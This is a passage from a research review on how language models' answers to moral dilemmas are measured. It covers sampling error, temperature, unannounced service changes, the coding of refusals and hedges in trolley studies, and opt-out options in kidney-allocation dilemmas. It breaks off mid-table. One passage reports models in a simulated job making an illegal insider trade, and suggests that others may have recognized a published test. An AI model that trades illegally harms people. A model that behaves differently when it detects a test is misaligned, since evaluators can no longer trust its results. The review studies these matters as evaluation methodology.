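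*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) applied MoralChoice's entropy measure more narrowly, to six repeats of each scenario on four newer models, and found the models generally consistent. It describes these as repeats of the same prompt, so a model that chose its answers by the form of the question would have got a perfect score.

A steady answer under every form of a question does not mean that the judgement behind it is sound. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model by rewarding its own moral arguments. On MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios, reversing the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. Putting four sample answers in the original model's prompt lowered the figure to 2.1%. But training barely changed how much the model's answers depended on who was telling the story. On a separate test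 that tells a conflict from each side in turn, it sided with both narrators 45% of the time before training and 44% afterwards.

### How precise is a percentage?

If each response is an independent draw, the standard error of a share *p* from *n* valid responses is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 100 responses and a true share of 50%, that is 5 percentage points. A 95% margin of error is about twice as wide.

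| True share | Margin with 100 responses | Margin with 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±9.8 points | ±3.1 points |
| 90% | ±5.9 points | ±1.9 points |

Ten times as many responses make the margin of error only about three times smaller. The formula also fails when a model always or never refuses, because it then gives a margin of zero. If a model never refuses in 100 requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate has about a 1 in 20 chance of refusing none of them. After 1,000 requests without a refusal, the limit is about 0.3%.

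All of these margins apply to one prompt. Suppose the wording of a dilemma shifts a model's true rate by a standard deviation of *w* from one version to the next. With *K* wordings, chosen at random from the reasonable ones, and *n* responses to each, the standard error of the average is

√(*w*² / *K* + *v* / (*Kn*)),

where *v* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Extra responses to the same wording shrink only the second term. If *w* is 20 points and the model's overall average is 50%, then raising the number of responses to a single wording from 100 to 1,000 lowers the error from 20.5 points to 20.1. Spreading those 1,000 responses over ten wordings lowers it to 6.5.

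A 20-point standard deviation is plausible. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) placed models in a simulated job where they could trade illegally on inside information, and varied morally irrelevant details. Llama 3.3 never made the trade under some company names and made it 88.7% of the time under others. Each version had 300 responses, so sampling error was at most about 3 points. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS never made the trade in any version. They may firmly object to insider trading, or they may have recognized a published test.

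Huang measured how much numerical ratings of the same moral dilemma varied when a question was repeated and when its form changed. In the typical configuration, repeats accounted for 9.8% of the variation, and the form of the question accounted for the rest. Which end of the scale meant "acceptable" affected the ratings much more than whether the scale ran to 10 or to 100. Even at temperature 1, 40% of the repeated questions got the same answer every time, so repeating those further would have added very little.

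### Why 1,000 answers are not 1,000 respondents

A survey of 1,000 people samples a population, and a result of 60% means about 600 of them gave that answer. A thousand responses from a model are more like 1,000 answers from one person whose memory is wiped after each. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that the responses may well be independent draws from the model's probabilities, but they share the same parameters and training. Treating them as separate participants overstates the sample size and understates the margin of error.

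The right sample size depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

| Conclusion about | One observation is |
|---|---|
| This model's answers to this prompt | A response |
| This model's answers to this dilemma, however worded | A wording |
| This model's choices in sacrificial dilemmas | A dilemma |
| Language models in general | A model |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise recommends planning a study around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of responses. Even the last row of the table may overstate the sample size, because models from the same company can share training data and methods.

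Counting repeated answers as separate observations can change whether a difference looks significant. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini and colleagues had 240 responses from each model on the harm statements, ten for each of 24 prompts. ChatGPT averaged 3.03 and humans 3.31, a difference they report as statistically significant. If all 240 responses count separately, the gap of 0.28 is more than twice its standard error of about 0.12. But if the ten repeats of each prompt had always agreed, there would be only 24 separate observations, and the standard error would be about 0.30, larger than the gap. GPT-4's gap of 1.27 is large enough to be significant under either calculation.

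How often repeated answers agree is worth reporting. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations the same questions about healthcare decisions, repeating each question ten times. In the median configuration, the most common answer made up 63% to 84% of responses, depending on the question. The paper compares this with a chance level of 20% on a five-point scale. That is too low, because the most common answer among ten random ones would make up about 38% of them on average. The models were still much more consistent than chance, though by less than the paper implies.

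### Temperature 0 and temperature 1

At temperature 1, the program draws answers from the model's unaltered probabilities, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so repeated sampling estimates how often the model would give each answer. At temperature 0, a model with a 51% probability of giving the one-word answer "pull" will give it every time.

For longer responses, temperature 0 can produce the less common verdict. Suppose a model can open its response in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The most likely opening always leads to "pull", and the other two always lead to "don't pull". The verdict is then "don't pull" in 60% of responses at temperature 1, but "pull" in every response at temperature 0. The same can happen with refusals, so a refusal rate at temperature 0 may be far above or below the rate users see at the default setting.

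The insider-trading experiments show that temperature can have a large effect on some models and none on others. Each model answered 300 times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of responses at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Qwen3 went from 1.7% to about 30%, and Mistral Small stayed between 59% and 76%. Three models never made the trade at any temperature.

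DeepSeek's 5.3% also shows that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical responses in practice, since a fully repeatable model would have scored either 0% or 100%. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* found differences of 3 to 10 points between runs of 300 at the same temperature, and these were no smaller at temperature 0. Sampling alone could produce differences of that size at temperature 1, but there should have been none at temperature 0.

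Moral surveys that checked several temperatures have mostly found smaller effects. Marraffini and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and report no relevant difference at 0. In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024), four models' choices stayed at least 79% consistent at five temperatures from 0 to 1, although their ratings of how firmly they held those choices were less stable. But consistency still depends on temperature. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model a higher robustness score the less its repeated answers vary. The score falls quickly as the temperature rises and becomes infinite at 0, so two models' scores are comparable only at the same temperature.

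Temperature 1 is better for estimating a utilitarian rate because it preserves the difference between a slight leaning and a firm one. Temperature 0 makes sense if the model will run at that setting in a product. Researchers can't always choose, since some of the reasoning models in Huang's study accept only their default temperature.

### When the model changes but its name does not

Repeated sampling assumes that every response comes from the same model. In a supplement to the main study, Huang tested this assumption by comparing Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers from June and August 2026 across 768 matched trials. The model name, effort setting and questions were the same in both months.

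With reasoning off, the effect of printing one option before the other shrank from −0.176 to −0.091 between the two dates. The yes-or-no bias, measured by reversing the question, was −0.273 on both dates, so a study that tracked only that bias would have found no change. The drop in the order effect is somewhat uncertain because it is based on 11 matched groups of questions, but the effect also fell by 41% to 48% in two larger comparisons.

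Other behaviour changed more visibly. On low effort, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and none in August. It also began refusing the two dilemmas about a vet. A researcher who measured its refusal rate only in June would have missed this change.

Anthropic says in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. It says the surrounding software may change, including the safety classifiers and the code that samples tokens, and describes the effects as minor. Huang couldn't identify which part had changed and found no announcement of the change.

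Some of the disagreement between a model's answers on different dates comes only from random sampling. When Huang sent identical prompts again two to four weeks later, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8% of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna matched its earlier answers only 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days, but its average stance barely changed. An unchanged model that gave its most likely answer with 92% probability on every question would also match its earlier answers about 85% of the time.

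The program that sends the question can also alter the prompt. Huang intercepted what three command-line tools sent to their models. By default, Anthropic's tool added a software-engineering prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools. OpenAI's Codex added a prompt of 21,335 characters. No setting removed all of the extra text, so sending a trolley question through such a tool gives the model a different prompt than sending it directly. Huang's June and August comparison used the same tool both times, and the added text differed only in dates and version numbers.

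Collecting more responses over a longer period can make an estimate worse by mixing answers from before and after a change. Huang recommends recording the date of every request and repeating some of the old questions before combining data from different months.

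## How much do non-answers and wording change the measured utilitarian rate?

In March 2026, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 14% of its responses to one prompt and 100% to another. Both prompts asked "Should I pull the lever?", but only the second described the scene. The figures come from a dispute over whether OpenAI's models became more utilitarian when the company trained them to reason. Most responses to the first prompt were neither yes nor no, so the dispute is also about how to count non-answers.

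### Did reasoning make ChatGPT more utilitarian?

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compares GPT-4o with o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that reasons before it answers. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that people reach utilitarian judgments through deliberation and deontological ones more through emotion. If language models worked similarly, o1-mini would sacrifice one person more readily than GPT-4o.

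The researchers sent each dilemma to each model 1,000 times. The switch prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and told the model to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt followed the same pattern. Neither prompt described the scene. The researchers asked for the number of deaths to catch misunderstandings. They coded hedges as "Other" and refusals as "N/A".

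Himmelreich sent the same prompts on March 5, 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used its successor, o3-mini, and the larger reasoning model o3. He also tested the same version of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, neither of which is a reasoning model. In the table, non-answers are the sum of "Other" and "N/A", and all figures are percentages of 1,000 responses.

| Study | Model | Switch: yes | Switch: no | Switch: non-answer | Footbridge: yes | Footbridge: no | Footbridge: non-answer |
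|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer and colleagues | GPT-4o | 41.5 | 30.7 | 27.8 | 0.0 | 89.0 | 11.0 |
| Pfeffer and colleagues | o1-mini | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 40.1 | 19.4 | 40.5 |
| Himmelreich | GPT-4o | 30.3 | 20.7 | 49.0 | 0.1 | 96.1 | 3.8 |
| Himmelreich | GPT-4o-mini | 99.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| Himmelreich | o3-mini | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 88.5 |
| Himmelreich | o3 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 37.1 | 52.7 |

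Non-answers can't reverse the original finding on these prompts. Even if all of GPT-4o's non-answers in the first study had been yes, its rate would have been 69% in the switch case and 11% in the footbridge case, below o1-mini's rates of at least 99% and 40%.

Non-answers affect the size of the footbridge gap between the two models. Pfeffer and colleagues leave outright refusals out of their graph because they attribute them to OpenAI's content restrictions, but they keep the "Other" responses, which gives a gap of 60 percentage points. The gap is 40 points if all responses count and 67 if only committed answers do.

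The two studies also got different results from the same version of GPT-4o. In the switch case, its yes rate was 41.5% in the first study and 30.3% in the second, because it committed to an answer less often. When it did commit, it said yes at nearly the same rate, 57% in the first study and 59% in the second.

GPT-4o-mini answered yes in 99% of switch responses, but this may reflect a tendency to answer yes rather than a comparison of the lives at stake. In a later variant, where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, it still answered yes 91% of the time, as Himmelreich acknowledges in a footnote. This weakens his counterexample, which suggests that reasoning is not what makes a model utilitarian because GPT-4o-mini is not a reasoning model.

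*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) provides a better counterexample. It tested 52 models on self-driving-car dilemmas. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group and 0 means no preference, o1-mini scored about 1.0 and the GPT-4o models mostly scored about 0.7. The full o1 model also reasons, but its preferences resembled GPT-4o's, so reasoning alone does not explain o1-mini's higher score.

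### Where a refusal ends and a hedge begins

Because GPT-4o often apologized before discussing the dilemma, Himmelreich coded its 1,000 switch responses two ways. His strict coding counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry, but I can't", whatever follows. His matched coding puts the longer discussions under "Other", as the original study did.

| Coding | Yes | No | Other | N/A |
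|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 30.3% | 20.7% | 35.3% | 13.7% |
| Strict | 30.3% | 20.7% | 5.4% | 43.6% |

The refusal rate triples under the strict coding because 299 responses move from hedges to refusals. As Himmelreich notes, this doesn't change his main findings, because he calculates the yes rate from all responses. But if refusals were dropped and hedges kept, as in the original study's graph, GPT-4o's utilitarian rate would be 35% under the matched coding and 54% under the strict one.

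Small software details can also change how responses are classified. The o3 model writes curly apostrophes, so a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe would miss the word in its responses. Himmelreich's program had to convert the apostrophes in 134 responses.

A limit on response length can make an answer look like a refusal. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, a study of ratings rather than trolley problems, one model gave invalid responses 48.8% of the time. Across all the models, 915 of the 932 invalid responses stopped at the limit of 12 tokens. Some were cut off while introducing a rating, such as "As a responsible and honest assistant, I would rate the emotional". The researchers first described the invalid responses as mostly genuine refusals but later withdrew that description.

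### One hundred responses and three rates

On March 14, Himmelreich sent each model four versions of every dilemma, 100 times per version. The first was the original prompt, and the second changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes". The third described the scene instead of naming the dilemma. The fourth, which he calls neutral, named the dilemma but asked whether the act was "morally permissible". The cells below show the percentages of yes, no and non-answers, in that order.

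| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed order | Described | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14 / 17 / 69 | 14 / 14 / 72 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 88 / 12 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Switch, o3 | 86 / 0 / 14 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 97 / 1 / 2 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
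| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

In the first cell, GPT-4o's answers to the original switch prompt, the utilitarian rate is 14 / 100 = 14% of all responses, or 14 / (14 + 17) = 45% of committed answers. If the 69 non-answers could have gone either way, the rate is between 14% and (14 + 69) / 100 = 83%.

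To see what each figure assumes, let *y* be the share of yes, *n* the share of no and *u* the share of non-answers. Let *q* be the fraction of non-answers that would have been yes if the model had committed itself. The rate for a model that always answered would then be

*r* = *y* + *qu*.

Setting *q* to 0 gives 14%, and setting it to 1 gives 83%. Discarding the non-answers is the same as setting *q* = *y* / (*y* + *n*), or 45% here, which assumes that the 69 missing answers would have split the same way as the 31 that GPT-4o gave.

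That assumption may be wrong in either direction. The missing answers would contain a higher share of yeses than the 31 committed answers if a filter blocked responses that recommended killing someone, and a higher share of noes if the model declined mainly when it objected to the sacrifice. We can't tell from the committed answers which of these happened.

Discarding non-answers is even riskier when a study averages over several dilemmas, because it changes how much each dilemma counts. Suppose a model answers yes to the switch case 100 times out of 100, but in the footbridge case it refuses 90 times and answers no 10 times. Its utilitarian rate over both dilemmas is 50% of all responses but 91% of committed answers, because only 10 of the 110 committed answers come from the footbridge case.

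For GPT-4o, the described and permissible prompts gave rates of 100% and 99%, well above the upper limit of 83%, because the noes that made up 17% of its original responses almost disappeared under the new wordings. Non-answers can therefore account for at most 69 points of the rise from 14% to 100%, and the other 17 points must come from noes that became yeses.

Sampling error doesn't fully explain the gap. With 17 noes in 100 responses, the true share could plausibly be as low as 11%, which would raise the limit only to 89%. The larger sample from March 5 had 20.7% noes, which puts the limit at 79%. On these figures, the rewording changed the answers GPT-4o gave as well as how often it answered. Himmelreich's conclusion that refusals and indecision masked a utilitarian default in GPT-4o therefore can't be the whole explanation.

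### What o3's refusals turned into

In the footbridge case, o3's refusals fell from 55% to 28% when "No" came before "Yes" in the instruction. Its "No" answers rose from 40% to 66%, while its "Yes" answers rose only from 5% to 6%. The table shows the same calculation for all four prompts.

| Prompt to o3, footbridge case | Share of all responses | Share of committed answers | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
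| Original | 5% | 11% | 5–60% |
| Reversed order | 6% | 8% | 6–34% |
| Described | 43% | 61% | 43–73% |
| Permissible | 9% | 9% | 9–12% |

Discarding refusals assumes that they would have split between yes and no in the same proportion as the committed answers, and that holds fairly well here. Committed answers to the original prompt were 11% yes, so the 27 refusals that disappeared would be expected to become about three yeses and 24 noes. There were actually one more yes and 26 more noes, a difference within sampling error.

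In the switch case, the same reversal cut o3's non-answers from 14% to 6% and raised its yeses from 86% to 94%, even though "yes" now came second. A simple bias toward the first word therefore doesn't seem to explain o3's answers. The change is small, but it suggests that reversing the order made o3 more likely to give the answer it already gave most often. It is unclear why the order would affect whether o3 answers at all.

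Refusals can't explain why o3 endorsed pushing so much more often when the prompt described the scene than it did with the reversed prompt. The described prompt's range starts at 43%, above the reversed prompt's maximum of 34%. But the described prompt's range overlaps with the original prompt's, so a researcher who had tried only those two prompts could have attributed the entire difference between them to refusals.

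For o3-mini, the original prompt says almost nothing about pushing. With 86% refusals, its range runs from 2% to 88%.

Part of the original finding holds. When the prompt described the footbridge, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 71% of responses and o3 in 43%, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. But when Himmelreich asked whether pushing was permissible, GPT-4o-mini endorsed it most often of the four, in 92% of responses. All four models come from one company and differ in more than reasoning, so comparing them can't show whether reasoning caused the difference.

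### Did asking for advice cause the refusals?

Himmelreich thinks GPT-4o's rate is low in the switch case because "Should I pull the lever?" asks for advice about killing someone, which triggers refusals the model learned in safety training. He therefore regards the refusals as a reaction to the question's form rather than a moral judgement.

Some of the older data fits this. In the original study, o1-mini treated the footbridge question as a real crisis 28 times, about 8% of its refusals in that dilemma, and pointed the user to mental health resources. That is a natural reaction to "Should I push the person off the bridge?" taken literally.

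Further variants in the supplement to Himmelreich's paper make the explanation for GPT-4o harder to accept. The table quotes five of the supplement's switch prompts verbatim. Its last four columns give percentages of 100 responses.

| How the prompt presents the case | Question | Asks for number of deaths | Pull | Don't pull | Other | N/A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names it | Should I pull the lever? | Yes | 14 | 17 | 48 | 21 |
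| Describes it | Should I pull the lever? | No | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Names it | Is it morally permissible to pull the lever? | No | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names it | Should you pull the lever? | No | 38 | 59 | 3 | 0 |
| Names it | Should I NOT pull the lever? | No | 55 | 1 | 44 | 0 |

The second prompt keeps the words "Should I pull the lever?" but drew no refusals, so asking for advice can't have caused the refusals on its own.

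The request for a number of deaths may also cause refusals, since the only prompt in the table that produced outright refusals includes it. But that prompt is also the only one that combines "Should I pull the lever?" with the bare name of the dilemma, so that combination could be the cause instead. Sending the original prompt without the request for a number would distinguish the two explanations.

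Missing information probably played a part too. Several of the printed responses mention it, including a request to specify the scenario and a refusal to give a simple answer "without more context". Most of the "Other" responses with no refusal language contained requests for further details. Describing the scene supplies this information. But the permissibility question also names the dilemma without describing it, and GPT-4o answered that question every time.

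The results for the fourth prompt, "Should you pull the lever?", are evidence against a hidden utilitarian default. GPT-4o never refused and hedged only three times, but just 39% of its committed answers were yes, close to the 45% for the original prompt and far below 99%. It may have taken the question to be about what an AI should do, so the result doesn't prove that the missing answers to the original prompt would have been mostly no. It does show that non-answers can almost vanish without the answers becoming mostly utilitarian.

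Asking whether an act is permissible differs from asking "Should I?", because an act can be permissible without being what someone ought to do. Schelb and colleagues ran separate trolley experiments for the two questions, one asking whether turning the trolley was permissible and the other asking for a decision. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o-mini endorsed pushing in 7% of responses when asked "Should I?" and called it permissible in 92% when asked about permissibility. Someone who thought pushing was allowed but not required could consistently give both answers.

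If we should do something, it must also be permissible, so a model that answers consistently would endorse pushing no more often than it calls pushing permissible. Yet o3 endorsed pushing in at least 43% of responses to the "should" prompt, which described the scene, and called it permissible in at most 12% of responses to the "permissible" prompt, which only named the dilemma. Either describing the scene also affected o3's answers, or o3 treats the two questions inconsistently.

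Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked it in several ways whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. Without repeated answers to each wording, we can't tell how much of the variation came from the wording and how much from chance.

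### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original switch prompt in both of his experiments. On March 5, it answered yes in 30.3% of 1,000 responses, and the rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the session. On March 14, the same version of the model answered yes in 14% of 100 responses. If the true rate had still been 30%, the chance of a result that low would have been less than one in a thousand.

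Non-answers rose from 49% to 69% over the nine days, while "no" answers fell only from 21% to 17%. The utilitarian rate among committed answers fell from 59% to 45%, but the 45% is based on 31 answers and has a margin of error of about 18 points. The model clearly declined to choose more often on March 14, but it is uncertain whether its committed answers also became less utilitarian.

Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model, though he can't rule out other changes to the service. OpenAI's API returns a code that identifies the configuration behind each response, and he regrets not recording it. Changes to the service are less of a problem for the comparison between prompts, because he ran all the variants on March 14.

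### What other studies do with non-answers

Researchers handle non-answers in at least six ways. The table shows the result of each for the same 100 GPT-4o responses (14 yes, 17 no, 48 "Other" and 21 "N/A").

| Treatment | Example | Utilitarian rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count all responses and report non-answers separately | Himmelreich | 14% |
| Count non-answers as decisions not to act | Engel and colleagues | 14% |
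| Drop refusals but keep hedges | The graph by Pfeffer and colleagues | 18% |
| Drop all non-answers | Takemoto | 45% |
| Ask again until the model chooses | Samway and colleagues | About 45% |
| Split non-answers equally between the options | *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* | 48.5% |

Asking again in effect drops the non-answers too, so it also assumes that the missing answers resemble the others. The first two treatments give the same number but interpret it differently. Himmelreich's 14% leaves open what the other responses mean, while under Engel and colleagues' method the remaining 86% would count as choices of inaction.

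Bin Ahmad and Takemoto told each of their 52 models to pick "Case 1" or "Case 2" and followed Takemoto's earlier analysis, which discarded any response that didn't clearly pick one. The main article compares the models' preferences but leaves how often each gave a valid answer to the supporting material. A reader of the article alone can't tell whether a preference is based on nearly all of a model's responses or a selected part of them.

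Missing answers can matter more in these studies than their number suggests, because the published scores are differences. If a model saves the larger group in a share *p* of scenarios, its preference for larger groups is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

Any uncertainty in *p* doubles in the preference score, which runs from −1 to 1. In Takemoto's original data, GPT-4 gave no valid answer in 498 of 10,000 scenarios. If these were spread evenly across the kinds of scenario, its preference for larger groups could lie anywhere in a range 0.10 wide. Llama 2 gave no valid answer in 10,164 of 50,000, so under the same assumption its range is 0.41 wide. The later study includes the same Llama 2 results and treats a gap of roughly 0.3 from the human score as a sign that a model may be overemphasizing a principle.

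*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* applies the same coding rules to 75 model configurations. It finds that a tenfold increase in size brings a model's preferences about 21% closer to those of people. The analysis controls for model family, release date and reasoning, but not for how often each model gave a valid answer. If small models gave valid answers less often, or failed on particular kinds of scenario, some of the apparent effect of size could come from the missing answers. The paper's online table of valid-response rates could be used to check this.

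Neuman and colleagues count declining as a separate outcome. In their switch case, seven models pulled the lever and one declined, so the utilitarian rate is 88% across all eight models, or 100% across the seven that chose.

Huang also kept refusals separate from the scored answers. In the free-text test, 2.5% of responses lacked a commitment that both judges recognized, so they could change an overall rate by at most 2.5 points. Leaving the two vet dilemmas out of the main analysis keeps the models comparable but excludes the cases they most often declined to judge.

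## What happens when models are offered a way not to choose?

An opt-out option lets a model decline without breaking the answer format, so researchers don't have to judge whether an apology followed by a discussion is a refusal or a hedge. The wording of the option matters because flipping a coin settles who lives, unlike declining. "Treat both groups equally" rules out a reason for choosing but doesn't say what to do.

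### Equal treatment on the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine has no opt-out. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this was why its players seemed to value some kinds of people above others. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight questions about programming self-driving cars. About half had to say, for example, whether the car should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The rest could also answer that it should treat the lives of men and women equally.

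In one of Bigman and Gray's studies, 87.7% of people saved women over men when they had to choose, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. The 87.7% may reflect only a slight preference, since the two groups differed only in sex. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. In another of their studies, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considers only the situation, such as how many people are in each group, to one that also considers who they are. So an opt-out may affect the utilitarian rate much less than it affects measured preferences about sex or social status, at least for people.

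Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, objected to the wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). The two original options both contain the word "kill", while the third sounds entirely positive. They argue that it could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a further study, where the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues note that the new wording made equal treatment 16 to 27 percentage points less popular on half of the questions.

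Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that players could set after 13 decisions, one for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 players, the settings matched the game in showing strong preferences for saving humans, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians who cross legally. For sex, fitness, status and two other factors, the most common setting was the midpoint. Status was the only factor on which the settings clearly contradicted the game, where players had favoured people of high status.

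Each slider started at a position estimated from the player's own earlier choices, so a player who left it alone would seem to confirm the game's result. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the sliders that players had moved. They found the same pattern, though the starting point could still have influenced how far people moved them. The main remaining conflict is about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people, but the slider settings clearly favoured the young.

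### People who flip a coin over a kidney

McElfresh and colleagues (2021), in *Indecision Modeling*, studied a choice between two patients who need the same donor kidney. One version let people flip a coin instead of choosing. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, reused the scenarios and the human answers to see whether language models hesitate as people do. They report that the 2021 study found two kinds of explanation for indecision. People may think that both patients deserve the kidney or that neither does, or they may find the patients too similar to tell apart.

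Dickerson and colleagues used a fixed set of 14 pairs of patients who differ in age, drinking before diagnosis, or number of dependent children. Nine pairs differ in only one of these. People chose to flip a coin substantially more often than any of the models did, and at a fairly even rate across the pairs. Similarity alone can't easily explain that even rate, because it should have varied more if people flipped a coin only when the patients seemed alike. One pair is an 18-year-old and an otherwise identical 32-year-old, while another is a 90-year-old who doesn't drink and a 32-year-old who has two drinks a day.

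Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, offers another explanation in Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), the university's announcement of the results. People may flip a coin because they don't want to be the one who decides. This explanation fits the even spread better, since that reluctance could apply to any pair.

### Models that rarely flip the coin

Dickerson and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Gemini. Each prompt listed the options in the order "Choose Patient A, Flip a coin, Choose Patient B" and then described the two patients. Each model answered all 14 questions in one conversation, which the researchers repeated 60 times at temperature 1.

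The models rarely chose the coin flip. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the others but still well below the human rate. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced the coin flip with statements that might express indecision better: that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, or that the model needs more information. The wording somewhat affected the responses of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

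Models may have flipped the coin less often than people because each conversation contained the model's earlier answers, and a model that had picked a patient several times may have kept picking. When Dickerson and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation, three models flipped the coin slightly more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped it for two of the three pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always flipped it for one of those pairs. The conversation history had therefore reduced the number of coin flips, but not by enough to explain the gap between models and people.

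With the temperature raised to 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin almost every time. But both also produced large amounts of gibberish, and Dickerson and colleagues repeated the prompt until a clear decision appeared, so these choices are poor evidence of moral hesitation.

Without the coin option, the models' choices were also much more uniform than people's. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's responses. Dickerson and colleagues worry that a system this consistent hides reasonable disagreement from its users. That concern is separate from indecision, since people can disagree about a patient without any of them being unsure.

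### Can training teach a model when to hesitate?

Dickerson and colleagues next trained four open models on the decisions of 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They used 30 decisions from each person for training, 3,960 in all, and the remaining ten for testing. They trained the models with low-rank adaptation, a form of further training that needs little compute because it leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts only a small set of added weights.

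With the coin among the options, Qwen 3 14B's accuracy in predicting the human answers rose from 45% to 66%, and the other three models improved by 13 to 16 points. Qwen then did about as well as two simple statistical models trained only on this data, which scored 64% and 67%.

None of the four models had flipped a coin before training. Afterwards they did so fairly often, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had chosen a patient. When the person had flipped the coin, the models chose a patient more than 75% of the time.

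Some of these errors were unavoidable. The training data combined decisions from 132 people, and the prompts didn't identify the person whose decision the model had to predict. If one person flips a coin to decide between two patients and another picks the younger one, a model given only the pair can't predict both decisions correctly. Another test suggests that individual habits matter. Dickerson and colleagues fitted simple statistical models to 20 decisions from a single person, and these predicted that person's other 20 decisions with 71% to 76% accuracy. Language models given the same 20 decisions in their prompts reached only 43% to 54%.

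### Models that usually leave it to chance

Three of the same four researchers then found the opposite. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, published in August 2026, two patients again need the same kidney, but they differ only in that Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs. A doctor considers a relapse unlikely and expects both patients to do equally well after a transplant. The options are to choose Patient A, choose Patient B or decide randomly.

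Across 19 configurations, 12 models left the choice to chance in 82.6% of trials. In the human study that supplied the scenarios, only about 29% of people did so, while 67.6% chose Patient A. These models used the opt-out nearly three times as often as people did, whereas the earlier models had used it far less.

The pattern had exceptions. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A and never decided randomly. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human answers overall, but gave the kidney to Patient B in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% for people. The models also chose Patient A more often when both patients had known that the habit could damage their kidneys (24.2% of trials) than when they had had no easy way of knowing (7.5%).

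In a further experiment, the researchers tested four labels for the opt-out on five models. Four of the models ran both with and without reasoning, making nine configurations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the opt-out in every trial, whatever its label. Each configuration had the same number of trials, so we can subtract these two models to find what the other three did.

| Label of the third option | All five models | Without Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
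|---|---|---|
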